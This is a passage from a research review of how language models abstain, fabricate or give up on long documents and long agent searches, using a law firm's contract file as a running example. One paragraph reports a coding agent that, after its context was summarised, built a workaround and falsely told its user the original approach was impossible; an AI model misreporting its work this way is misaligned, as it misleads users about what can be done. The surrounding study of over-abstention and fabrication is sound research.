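But the guarantee covers the whole run of questions, not each file. If the firm asks 500 questions about short contracts and the software gets none wrong, the working limit rises to 0.30. When the long files arrive, the software can then show about 31 wrong answers beyond the usual 5% before the limit reaches zero. The overall error rate is still acceptable, but all the errors are in the long files. Keeping a separate working limit for each length band would prevent this, though each limit would be based on fewer questions.

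The step size is also hard to choose. With γ = 0.05, one wrong answer cuts the working limit from 5% to 0.25%, and the limit takes 19 questions without an error to recover. With a very small step, the software keeps showing wrong answers long after the files have changed. The original analysis assumed that the size of the change was known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) improves on it with a method that adapts as the size of the change varies.

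A harder problem is that the software can only adjust for errors that users report. A lawyer who believes a wrong answer of "thirty days" won't report it, so the software will count it as right and lower its threshold. A wrong "there is no exclusivity clause" might go unreported for years. If users notice only one wrong answer in three, the software will keep reported errors at 5% while actual errors run at 15%.

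Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method that limits the error rate among the answers a chat system shows, using the feedback such systems actually get, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on those answers. It uses each rating to evaluate other thresholds as well as the one in use. If the software shows "thirty days" at a confidence of 0.85 and the lawyer gives it a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.85 would have allowed the same mistake, so the software can count the error against all of them. Withholding an answer shows only that every higher threshold would have withheld it too.

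The guarantee again applies to the average over a run. The possible excess over the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on factual questions and simulated dialogues, including runs that switched to a different set of questions partway through and runs in which an adversary chose the questions. They didn't test a change in context length. The method also treats the ratings as correct, so it can't account for a mistake that the lawyer doesn't notice.

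### When the unit is a whole conversation

All the case counts so far assume separate questions. The turns of one conversation aren't separate, because a model that misreads a contract at the third turn may repeat the mistake at the tenth. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) warns that pooled turns can carry much less information than their number suggests. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. For N turns in conversations of m turns each, with a correlation of ρ between turns of the same conversation, the number of independent cases they are worth is roughly

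N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Fifty conversations of 20 turns contain 1,000 answers. If the correlation between answers in the same conversation (ρ) is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 95 independent answers. If every turn in a conversation repeats the same success or failure, they provide as much as 50.

One solution is to treat each conversation as a single case. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) does this for software that predicts speakers' emotions. It calibrates on the error rate among the predictions made in each dialogue, counting a dialogue with no predictions as having no errors. Dependence between turns is then not a problem, but counting each dialogue only once leaves fewer cases. One of the paper's test sets has only 68 usable dialogues, so the results for it are uncertain.

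The lawyer's firm would have to mark 1,360 answers to get 68 cases, because each case would be a conversation of 20 turns. Since each case would include early and late turns, the threshold would at least reflect how errors build up as a conversation fills the context. But it would hold only for conversations of about the same length. If the lawyer continued to turn 60, the later answers would come from contexts longer than any in the calibration set, and the firm would again have no guarantee.

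## Whether models in long contexts invent answers, hedge or give up

A firm with no reliable threshold for long files depends on what its model does by default. Studies have found that models reading long documents often invent answers when the documents don't contain them, while agents on long searches often give up on questions they could have answered. Telling a model to be more cautious would help with invented answers but could easily make it give up more often, so the lawyer needs to know which problem to expect.

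### Questions about things that aren't there

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication in 35 open-weight models. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software. The test software filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Roig therefore knew the right answer to every question and didn't need people or another model to mark the replies.

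Two of the twelve question types tested for fabrication. One type was about something that appears nowhere in the documents, and the other was about a detail that a particular document leaves out. In the lawyer's case, these would be questions about the notice period for a supplier who isn't in the file and the late-delivery penalty in a contract that doesn't set one. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model answered wrongly.

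At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19%. It was still the best at 128,000 tokens, but its rate had nearly tripled to 3.19%. At 200,000 tokens, every model was above 10%. These figures use the best of four temperature settings for each model, so rates should be higher when the temperature hasn't been tuned.

The jump at 200,000 tokens is partly due to a change in which models were tested. Roig tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and only 11 at 200,000, leaving out those that didn't natively support the longer inputs. None of the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were tested at 200,000. Comparing only the 11 models tested at every length is fairer.

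| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |

All 11 models had a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for more than half of the average rise. The other nine models' rates rose by about 9 points on average. Longer inputs also contained more documents, so length may not be the only cause.

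A low fabrication rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that replied "not in the documents" to every question would have a rate of zero. Seven of the 26 models invented answers less often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and several of them were among the weakest in the test. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell from 47% to 28%, but even at 32,000 tokens it could answer only 15% of the questions about facts in a single document.

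A model's ability to find facts was largely separate from its ability to avoid inventing them. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both found about 90% of the facts that were in single documents, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the probes and Llama to 49.5%. Model family predicted fabrication better than size did, which fits the differences Chroma saw between Claude and GPT models. Roig thinks the cause is training. The study did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini models, and nobody has repeated it with a different test.

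### A patient's whole history or a selection

Models might invent fewer answers if they were given less text. Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, asked four small models 1,000 questions about patients' hospital histories, which averaged about 35,000 tokens. For 286 of the questions, the history did not support the premise. Such a question might ask why doctors stopped a drug they had continued, and the model should point out the problem.

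The models did so only 14.8% of the time with the full history in the context, the worst result of the five set-ups tested. The best was semantic retrieval, at 33.5%. In that set-up, a model wrote up to ten short facts about each hospital stay, and software then selected up to 7,000 tokens of the facts closest in meaning to the question.

Much of that gap comes from Mistral 7B, which failed to produce a valid answer to 821 of the 1,000 questions when it had the full history. The researchers counted those failures as wrong. Without Mistral, the averages are 14.0% and 23.9%, so the gap shrinks from about 19 points to 10.

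Semantic retrieval also lowered scores on questions that the history could answer. The other three models averaged 57.4% on these with the full history and 47.7% with the selected facts. Combining the facts with passages from the original record beat the full history on both types of question, with averages of 61.8% on answerable questions and 25.4% on those with bad premises. The models still missed about three in four bad premises.

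### When something looks like an answer

Small models can be very good at abstaining when the information they need is missing. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters questions, each with five passages, and told them to abstain if the passages weren't enough to answer. When none of the passages contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the time.

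The models did much worse when one of the passages supported a wrong answer. For the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you?'", Setiawan took a passage about the singer Tami Lynn and changed her name to Anne Archer. With a passage like this among the five, the models answered 41.6% of the questions on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted answer and 3% were correct.

This helps explain why the clinical results were much worse than Setiawan's results with missing evidence. The false premises in the clinical questions came from hospital stays that nearly fitted, so the history contained something close to what the question asked for. Similarly, a model might correctly tell the lawyer "there is no late-delivery penalty" when given the short contract, but report another supplier's penalty when given the file.

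The models had little chance of catching some of Setiawan's edits, because nothing in the five passages contradicted the false name. The lawyer's file does contain a clue, since each contract names its supplier. Such clues seem to help models catch a false name. The models answered 14% to 28% of questions that required linking two facts, where a changed name often broke the link, compared with 43% to 74% of simpler questions.

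Asking the models to reason about whether the passages were sufficient lowered the average only from 41.6% to 37.8%. Under a stricter check, each model answered again from memory alone and abstained if it confidently gave a different answer. This cut the average to 13.3%, but the models also withheld half of the answers they would otherwise have got right from good passages. The check would not help the lawyer, because a model has no memory of a private contract to compare with.

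Setiawan concludes that an instruction to abstain makes a model check whether it has enough information, not whether the information is right. Joren, Zhang and colleagues had already defined "enough" in *Sufficient Context* (2024), where a context is sufficient for a question if it supports some plausible answer, even a wrong one. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

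In tests with up to 6,000 tokens of context, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well when the context had enough information to answer the question, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it didn't. Abstaining every time the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers, because leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined a rating of whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. This raised the share of given answers that were correct, with the largest gain ranging from 2% to 10% depending on the model.

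A sufficiency rating can't catch the lawyer's original problem, because the file does contain the sixty-day clause. The rating could help with the missing penalty, but it gets harder to use as files grow. One of the raters could read only 1,600 tokens at a time, so the researchers split the context into pieces and called the whole context sufficient if any piece was. The lawyer's file would make 125 pieces. If the rater wrongly passed 2% of irrelevant pieces, independently of one another, the chance that it would pass at least one is

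1 − 0.98¹²⁵ ≈ 0.92

and it would nearly always report that the file sets a penalty.

### Agents that stop too soon

Xia and colleagues studied the opposite failure. They had four large open models research hard questions for up to 100 turns, with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, and sorted the runs by how they ended. In a confident answer, the agent judged that it had met every condition in the question. In an uncertain answer, it named an answer but said that something remained unverified. Other runs ended without an answer, either because the agent gave up or because it ran out of turns or context. The table gives the results on BrowseComp, a set of web-research questions, where no run ended because it ran out of turns or context.

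| Model | Confident, right | Uncertain, right | Confident, wrong | Uncertain, wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.8% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 33.6% | 19.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 19.6% | 38.6% |
| GLM-5.0 | 41.8% | 2.8% | 10.6% | 26.2% | 18.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.2% | 1.8% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 5.2% |

Between 45% and 58% of the runs ended with the agent giving up or offering an uncertain wrong answer, compared with 14% to 26% on two other sets of questions. Confident errors tended to come early in a search, while giving up and uncertain errors became more common as the context grew, long before the context window was full.

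The researchers ran each question five times, and these endings were common among the failed runs even on questions that the same model usually got right. The difficulty of the questions therefore doesn't fully explain them. The agents often could have found the answer but stopped before they did.

To look for a cause, Xia and colleagues had another model label which steps of each search showed struggling, meaning repeated failure or no progress. Searches with more struggling generally ended inconclusively more often than others of similar length, and longer searches did so more often than shorter ones with similar amounts of struggling. This is only a correlation, since harder questions produce both more struggling and more inconclusive endings.

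When an agent gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, the researchers prompted it to continue, up to twice per run, but this made almost no difference. GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures on BrowseComp went from 58.2% to 57.8%, and Qwen's from 53.4% to 53.0%. The prompt left all the failed searches in the context. Telling a model to recheck its maths was similarly ineffective while the text of Shakespeare's plays still came before the problem in its context.

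### Whether the agents were right to doubt

On BrowseComp, the agents' doubts reliably indicated which runs had failed. Confident answers were right 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, while only 3% to 6% of the other runs had reached the right answer. Showing only the confident answers would have cut the error rate from 55–66% to 20–26% and withheld very few right answers.

So an agent that rightly doubts its answer can still be wrong to stop. "I couldn't find it" was accurate for that run, but another run on the same question might have succeeded. A user would be misled if they took it to mean that nobody could find the answer.

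The signal was less reliable on the other question sets. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the agents searched a fixed collection of documents instead of the web, 51% to 88% of the uncertain answers were right, so withholding them would have been a mistake. On xbench-DeepSearch, about a third of the confident answers were wrong. The lawyer's file is also a fixed collection, so an agent's hedged answers about it may be worth reading rather than hiding. A firm would have to check on its own questions whether its agent's hedged answers are usually right.

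The researchers also used the doubts to choose between runs. They ran each question eight times, had another model discard the runs that ended with the first model expressing doubt or giving up, and took the most common answer among the rest. Compared with a vote among all eight runs, this raised average accuracy over the three question sets from 64.9% to 69.4% for Qwen and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7. Across three ways of picking the final answer, the gain was between 2.6 and 4.9 points.

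This filter reads the agent's reasoning just before its answer. Xia and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because their developers usually hide that reasoning. It is also unclear whether agents working on coding tasks fail in the same way.

### Whether the task explains the difference

The findings conflict partly because the tests detect different errors. When a question asks about something missing from the documents, declining is always correct, so the test can only show that a model abstains too little. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, so giving up always counts as a failure. The same model could invent answers on the first test and give up on the second without becoming more or less cautious overall.

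Both tests included GLM-4.7. With 200,000 tokens of documents, it invented answers to 47% of Roig's probes. On BrowseComp, it gave up in 39% of its runs and was confidently wrong in 8%. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain why the two tests gave different results. The comparison is rough because many BrowseComp runs ended well short of 200,000 tokens, and at 128,000 tokens GLM-4.7 invented answers to only 10% of Roig's probes.

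Whether a model invents an answer or gives up probably depends mostly on what fills its context. A failed search leaves a written trace, such as a page without the expected name or a remark by the agent that it is stuck. After thirty failed searches, the context contains a lot of evidence that the agent won't succeed. When a model overlooks a clause in a long document, the context contains no such trace, and it may well contain a similar clause that looks like the answer. In both cases the model follows what its context seems to support, so it gives up after the failed searches and answers from the wrong clause in the document.

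If this is right, the lawyer could see both failures with the same file. A model that receives all 300 pages at once might invent a late-delivery penalty. An agent that opens the documents one by one might give up after reading forty without finding the sixty-day clause. Nobody seems to have run this comparison. It would require one set of documents, some questions that the documents answer and some that they don't, and the same models reading them both ways.

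### Clearing the context

A model that detects a problem with its context could clear out the context and carry on instead of abstaining. Coding tools already do something similar, called compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the context with a summary. According to *CTXAgent* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code does this when the context window is nearly full, and OpenAI's Codex does it at a set limit. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found only one agent, Cline, that lets the model decide when to compact.

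Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of keeping the context short. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp. The sub-agents in the last row carry out part of the search in a separate context and return only a summary.

| Method | Right | Confidently wrong | Gave up or uncertain and wrong | Ran out of turns or context | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 11.6% | 53.4% | 0% | 22 |
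| Summarise at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 42 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 13.0% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 58 |
| Delete old search results at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 19.0% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 41 |
| Use sub-agents | 54.0% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57 |

With shorter contexts, Qwen gave up much less often and found more right answers. This is stronger evidence that accumulated context causes agents to stop early, because the researchers changed the context themselves. But many runs that used to end with Qwen giving up now continued until they hit the limit, at more than twice the cost. Deleting old results also produced more confident errors, which are the worst outcome for the lawyer. The best method depended on the model, with sub-agents clearly best for Qwen but among the worst for GLM-4.7.

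Using signs of trouble to decide when to summarise the context did not improve scores. One method summarised the context whenever the model had struggled in at least half of its last ten steps. Averaged over the three sets of questions, it scored 59.3% with Qwen and 60.3% with GLM-4.7, compared with 59.3% and 60.4% for summarising whenever the context reached a fixed length.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, got a better result by having the model choose when to summarise its context. They asked whether an agent can recognise its own context rot without training. When they gave models only a tool for summarising, some used it at unhelpful moments and others hardly used it. With the tool alone, GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-4.7, averaged 41.0% on three sets of search questions. This was no better than the 41.5% it scored when its context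 was summarised at a fixed length, though both beat the 36.6% it scored with no summaries.

The researchers then added a short set of rules, which the software gave the model at regular intervals. Under these rules, the model had to summarise after finishing part of the task or when it was close to an answer, and wait if it was partway through a derivation or stuck. It had to support its decision with exact quotes from its own work. With the rules, GLM-4.7-Flash's average rose to 46.4%.

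The rules have the model judge whether it has reached a good place to pause, not whether its context has made it unreliable, although Li and colleagues describe them as closing a gap in models' self-knowledge. Judging when to pause is easier, and the model can do it from the text in front of it. Xia's method summarised when the agent was stuck, whereas these rules told the agent to wait. This difference may also explain why Xia's method gained nothing from its timing, since a summary written by a stuck agent may preserve the approach that isn't working.

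The same study gives a rough estimate of how much a model would gain from knowing when its answer is right. On olympiad maths problems, summarising every 16,000 tokens changed a small Qwen model's answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Accuracy was 41.4% with these fixed summaries and 45.5% with the rules. If the model had skipped the summary whenever its current answer was already right, accuracy would have been 52.9%. The rules achieved about a third of that possible gain over fixed summaries.

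All seven models in the study were open, and Li and colleagues think frontier models may detect context rot without such rules. *CTXAgent* uses a lighter version of the rules, with two tools and one paragraph of guidance. It argues that only the model can determine when it has finished a task and no longer needs the files it read.

### What a summary loses

Compaction can damage the agent's judgement in other ways. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries preserve an agent's goal and progress but drop some of its rules. The agent can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that was only in the conversation once a summary leaves it out. If the lawyer began by writing "tell me if the file doesn't settle the question", a summary could remove that instruction to abstain. The paper also found that no compaction method consistently beat letting the model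 write its own summary. It argues that most benchmarks don't reveal what compaction loses because agents can recover what they need from disk.

Summarising an agent's context can also lead it to claim falsely that something can't be done. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, describe a coding agent that had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted. Before the agent had built anything, software summarised its context. The agent then built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

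The researchers reran the session from just before the summary. With compaction switched off, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. They also tested their own method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word, and tells the agent what has been removed. With it, the agent kept to its plan about twice as often as with an ordinary summary. This is a single case with a fairly small model, but like the reply about the tomato saplings, it is an example of the state of the context leading a model to wrongly say it can't do something.

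### Reading more when in doubt

An uncertain model can also be given more of the text to read. In *UT-ACA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a long text into small blocks and normally lets the model attend to only a few of them. After the model proposes each token, a detector estimates whether the token is correct, part of an "unknown" reply, or made up. If either of the last two is more likely than "correct", the software discards the token, brings in more blocks and has the model try again.

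The detector combines the model's internal activity with the gap between its two highest token scores. The gap alone gave 55.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the full detector reached 83.4%. The researchers note that a model can produce the words "I don't know" with very high confidence, so token scores may make an abstention look like a right answer. They therefore treat "unknown" as a separate category.

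In a test on short synthetic biographies, the system answered 99.1% of questions correctly using an average of 29 tokens of context. Accuracy was 91.4% with a fixed 32 tokens and 99.8% with 48. Like other probes, the detector needed thousands of labelled examples. It also learned to recognise when the model had received too little of the text, whereas the lawyer's model received all of it and still picked the wrong clause.

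Rereading makes false alarms much cheaper. In the earlier example of a model that gets 2% of 1,000 questions wrong, the warning signal flagged 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. If the software withheld all 114, the firm would pay people $22,800 to find the clauses, at $200 each. If the model reread the text for each of the 114 instead, at $1 each time, the firm would pay $114.

It can also reduce the need to abstain. Suppose the model's confidence is accurate and stands at 70%. With a wrong answer costing $1,000, answering has an expected cost of $300, so Chow's rule says to abstain for $200. Now suppose a second reading raises the confidence to 95% half the time and lowers it to 45% the other half. The software would answer in the first case and abstain in the second, at an expected cost of

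$1 + 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $200 = $126

The second reading helps only if it gives the model information about whether its answer was right. If the model finds the same wrong clause again and its confidence still rises to 95%, the lawyer gets "thirty days" with more assurance than before.

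## Whether training models to abstain makes them less helpful

Training a model to abstain usually makes it withhold some right answers along with the wrong ones. How many it withholds depends on how well the model's confidence separates the two, and on how confident it is trained to be before it answers. Recent methods have made models abstain far more often when a question lacks information, and in good cases the models lost only about three right answers per hundred answerable questions. But researchers developed these methods mostly on short inputs, so the results may not carry over to a 300-page file.

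### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it an average of

p − k(1 − p)

points. This is more than 0 only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. On ten questions where the model is 40% sure, guessing scores 4 points on average and abstaining scores none. With k = 1, each wrong answer loses a point, so guessing scores 4 − 6 = −2 points on average and the model should abstain. With k = 4, the model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure, the same cut-off that Chow's rule gave for the lawyer's firm.

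Most tests set k to 0. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its marking guide suggests that an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding separate hallucination tests won't help much as long as the tests developers care about most still reward guessing.

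They propose changing those main tests instead. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and the model would lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when it is 75% and 9 points when it is 90%. Some human exams already work similarly, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT.

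Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because the right penalty depends on how much harm the error does. Getting an acronym wrong does less harm than getting a lift's weight limit wrong. If models aren't told the penalty, a bold model will do best under some penalties and a cautious one under others. A single model that is told the penalty can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers.

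### How a penalty changes the scores

In the 2026 version of the work, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is k = 1.

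| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 61% | 9% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 42% | 14% | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 36% | 15% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 34% | 20% | 0.14 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 7 right ones, so it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and lost 10 right ones, so the penalty has to be just over half a point.

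Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still answered too often without the check. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Claude Opus 4.5's results also give a rough idea of how much its usual caution lowers its accuracy. Without instructions, it left about 33% of the questions unanswered. When it was instructed always to guess, its share of right answers rose from 37% to 46%. If it guessed on every question it had been declining, and its other answers stayed the same, about 9 of every 33 new guesses were right and 24 were wrong. Declining those questions therefore lowered its accuracy but was the better choice at a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

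Abstaining tends to look like a small loss when the questions are about obscure facts. A model that never learned someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so declining almost never withholds a right answer. But in the example of the firm's long files, the model is right 60% of the time, so most of its abstentions will withhold right answers unless it can tell which answers are wrong.

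### Objections to stating a target

People rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering. A lawyer, for example, might ask only how many days' notice a contract requires. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated confidence target are closer to ordinary use in this respect. Even a model that followed stated targets perfectly would need a sensible default for people who don't state one.

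Another objection is that every major benchmark would have to change its scoring, as Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* points out. Until they do, a developer whose model abstains more often ranks lower against its competitors. If xAI had added the consistency check to Grok 4, the model's accuracy would have dropped from 49% to 36%, just below that of Claude Opus 4.5 without the check, even though Grok would have made only about a third as many errors.

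The scoring also has no category for hedged answers, and Kalai and colleagues say it would be desirable to extend the scheme to them.

The main weakness of a confidence target on long inputs is that it relies on the model's confidence being accurate. A target of 80% would still let through the answer "thirty days", because the model is 85% confident in it. Training with penalties on short questions could teach a model to apply a target without teaching it that it is overconfident on long files.

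### What reasoning training does to abstention

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding final answers that software can check, such as the result of a maths problem. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get no reward, this training uses the k = 0 scheme.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Across 20 sets of questions, the reasoning versions were on average 24% less likely to abstain when they should have. They did worse even on maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Raising one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens made its answers more accurate but didn't improve its abstention, which got worse on one of the sets.

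The same study looked at Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on example answers, and then on preferences between answers, mostly improved abstention. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then reduced it. Song, Shi and Zhao, who created the unsolvable maths problems used by Liu and colleagues, call this kind of loss the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning.

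Questions whose context lacks a key detail, like the lawyer's question about a penalty that no contract sets, were an exception. Tülu became much less likely to abstain on these during the first stage of training, when it learned from example answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included too few such questions. If so, developers could fix the problem by adding more.

The reasoning comparison covers only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or earlier, and more reasoning had mixed effects on abstention in OpenAI's o1. The models hadn't lost the ability to abstain. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results of both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly raising the share of abstentions that were mistaken.

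### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train a model to report its confidence accurately and let someone else decide which answers to withhold. *CALIBER* does this with reinforcement learning. The model states its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. For the second rating, the relevant part of the reward is

c + 1 − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% costs the model 0.24 on average through the squared term, while stating 90% costs it 0.33. Honest reporting therefore earns more.

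The first c keeps the model trying to answer correctly. If a model is right with probability p and reports p, its average reward is

p + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + p²

which rises as p rises. Without that first c, the average would be 1 − p(1 − p). A model could then earn the full reward by always answering wrongly with 0% confidence, just as it could by always being right with 100% confidence.

The target for the first rating is instead the share of the model's attempts at the same question that are correct. Before it reasons, the model can only estimate how well it usually does on such a question, but afterwards it can judge the specific answer it wrote.

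On maths problems, this training gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that used a single rating. The model also had the highest AUROC, meaning its confidence best distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best method's. It also had the lowest ECE on two sets of science and trivia questions that weren't used in training.

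This approach doesn't train the model to withhold anything, so the firm can choose a strict cut-off for contract terms and a looser one for summarising emails. The firm would still have to check both cut-offs on long files.

### Training on one unanswerable question

Even very little training can change how often a model abstains. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not before it.

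The model learned from a frozen copy of itself. The copy's prompt included a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain. The model in training saw only the problem. In each of ten training steps, it wrote 32 attempts, and the update moved its next-token probabilities closer to the copy's. Nobody had to supply an answer or label the problem as unanswerable.

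Li and Gu then tested the models on 744 maths, history and science questions, a little over half of them unanswerable. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Right, answerable questions | Correctly declined, unanswerable questions | Declined, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0% |
| With the instruction in its prompt | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
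| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

Compared with the original model, training gained 39.1 points on unanswerable questions and lost 3.5 on answerable ones. If a right answer and a correct abstention count equally, training is worthwhile when more than about 8% of questions are unanswerable. But the instruction alone achieved most of the gain with almost no loss on answerable questions. Compared with the instruction, training gained another 11.3 points and lost another 3.2, which is worthwhile only if more than about 22% of questions are unanswerable. A firm that rarely asks unanswerable questions might do better with the instruction, unless fabrications harm it much more than missing answers do.

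The share of answerable questions the model declined also depended on the training example. Training on two other unanswerable problems made it decline 6.5% and 6.8% of them. Training on a short prompt that referred to a missing question and contained no maths raised correct abstentions to 76.2%, and the model declined only 0.6% of answerable questions. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the payphone problem, training on it no longer improved abstention.

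When the original model's reasoning explicitly identified missing information, the model still invented a figure more than two out of five times. Training cut that rate nearly tenfold, but a probe found no change in the model's internal ability to detect missing information. The training evidently made the model act on a signal it already had, which supports the view that incentives are a large part of the problem for questions of this kind.

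Acting on a signal that a problem is unsolvable can also reduce accuracy on solvable problems less than making a model stop sooner on every question. Liu and colleagues steered models towards abstaining when a probe detected an unsolvable problem, and compared this with Dynasor-CoT, a general method for ending reasoning early. For their weakest model, the probe-based method raised correct abstentions to 60.9% and cut accuracy on solvable problems by 1.1 points, while Dynasor-CoT raised correct abstentions to only 35.9% and cut accuracy by 6.7 points.

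### Raters, reward models and developers' norms

Much of a model's training depends on which answers people prefer, and work cited by Hu and colleagues suggests that people often prefer confident, direct replies. Long files probably strengthen this preference. A rater who compares "thirty days" with "I may have missed the relevant clause" can't tell which is better without searching a 300-page file, and the first reply looks more helpful.

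Developers often train a reward model to predict such preferences, then use its scores to train the assistant. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) first tested whether existing reward models preferred answers supported by the supplied documents. On a general test, most did only slightly better than chance.

A legal test used 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten passages. In some versions, one passage supported the answer, and in others, none did. Four language models wrote replies, and another model judged them. An abstention ranked above an attempted answer when the evidence was missing and below one when it was present, so the comparisons discouraged needless caution as well as fabrication.

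Fine-tuning on comparisons like these improved the models' ability to pick the better reply by up to 25.6 percentage points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also improved by up to 16.2 points on questions about American housing law. These scores measure how well a reward model chooses between replies, so an assistant trained with that reward model might still abstain too much.

Reply length caused an unexpected problem. Replies are commonly scored by adding up the log probabilities of their tokens, which are negative, so longer replies tend to score lower. If each token adds −0.5, a ten-token refusal scores −5 and a 200-token answer scores −100, whatever the evidence supports. On their legal test, Franzone and colleagues averaged the log probabilities over tokens and added training pairs whose replies were closer in length, which substantially improved the results. Without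 such corrections, a reward model that only favors short replies might seem to favor caution.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In OpenAI's summary of their work on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues cite the Spec's guidance that it is better for a model to express uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. This guidance has little effect if training rewards confident answers more.

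### Counting the good answers lost

A model can make fewer errors by requiring more confidence before it answers or by getting better at recognising its errors. Requiring more confidence also makes it withhold some right answers, whereas better recognition can reduce both wrong answers and abstentions on questions it would have answered correctly. A study that reports only how often a model declines unanswerable questions can't distinguish between these two changes.

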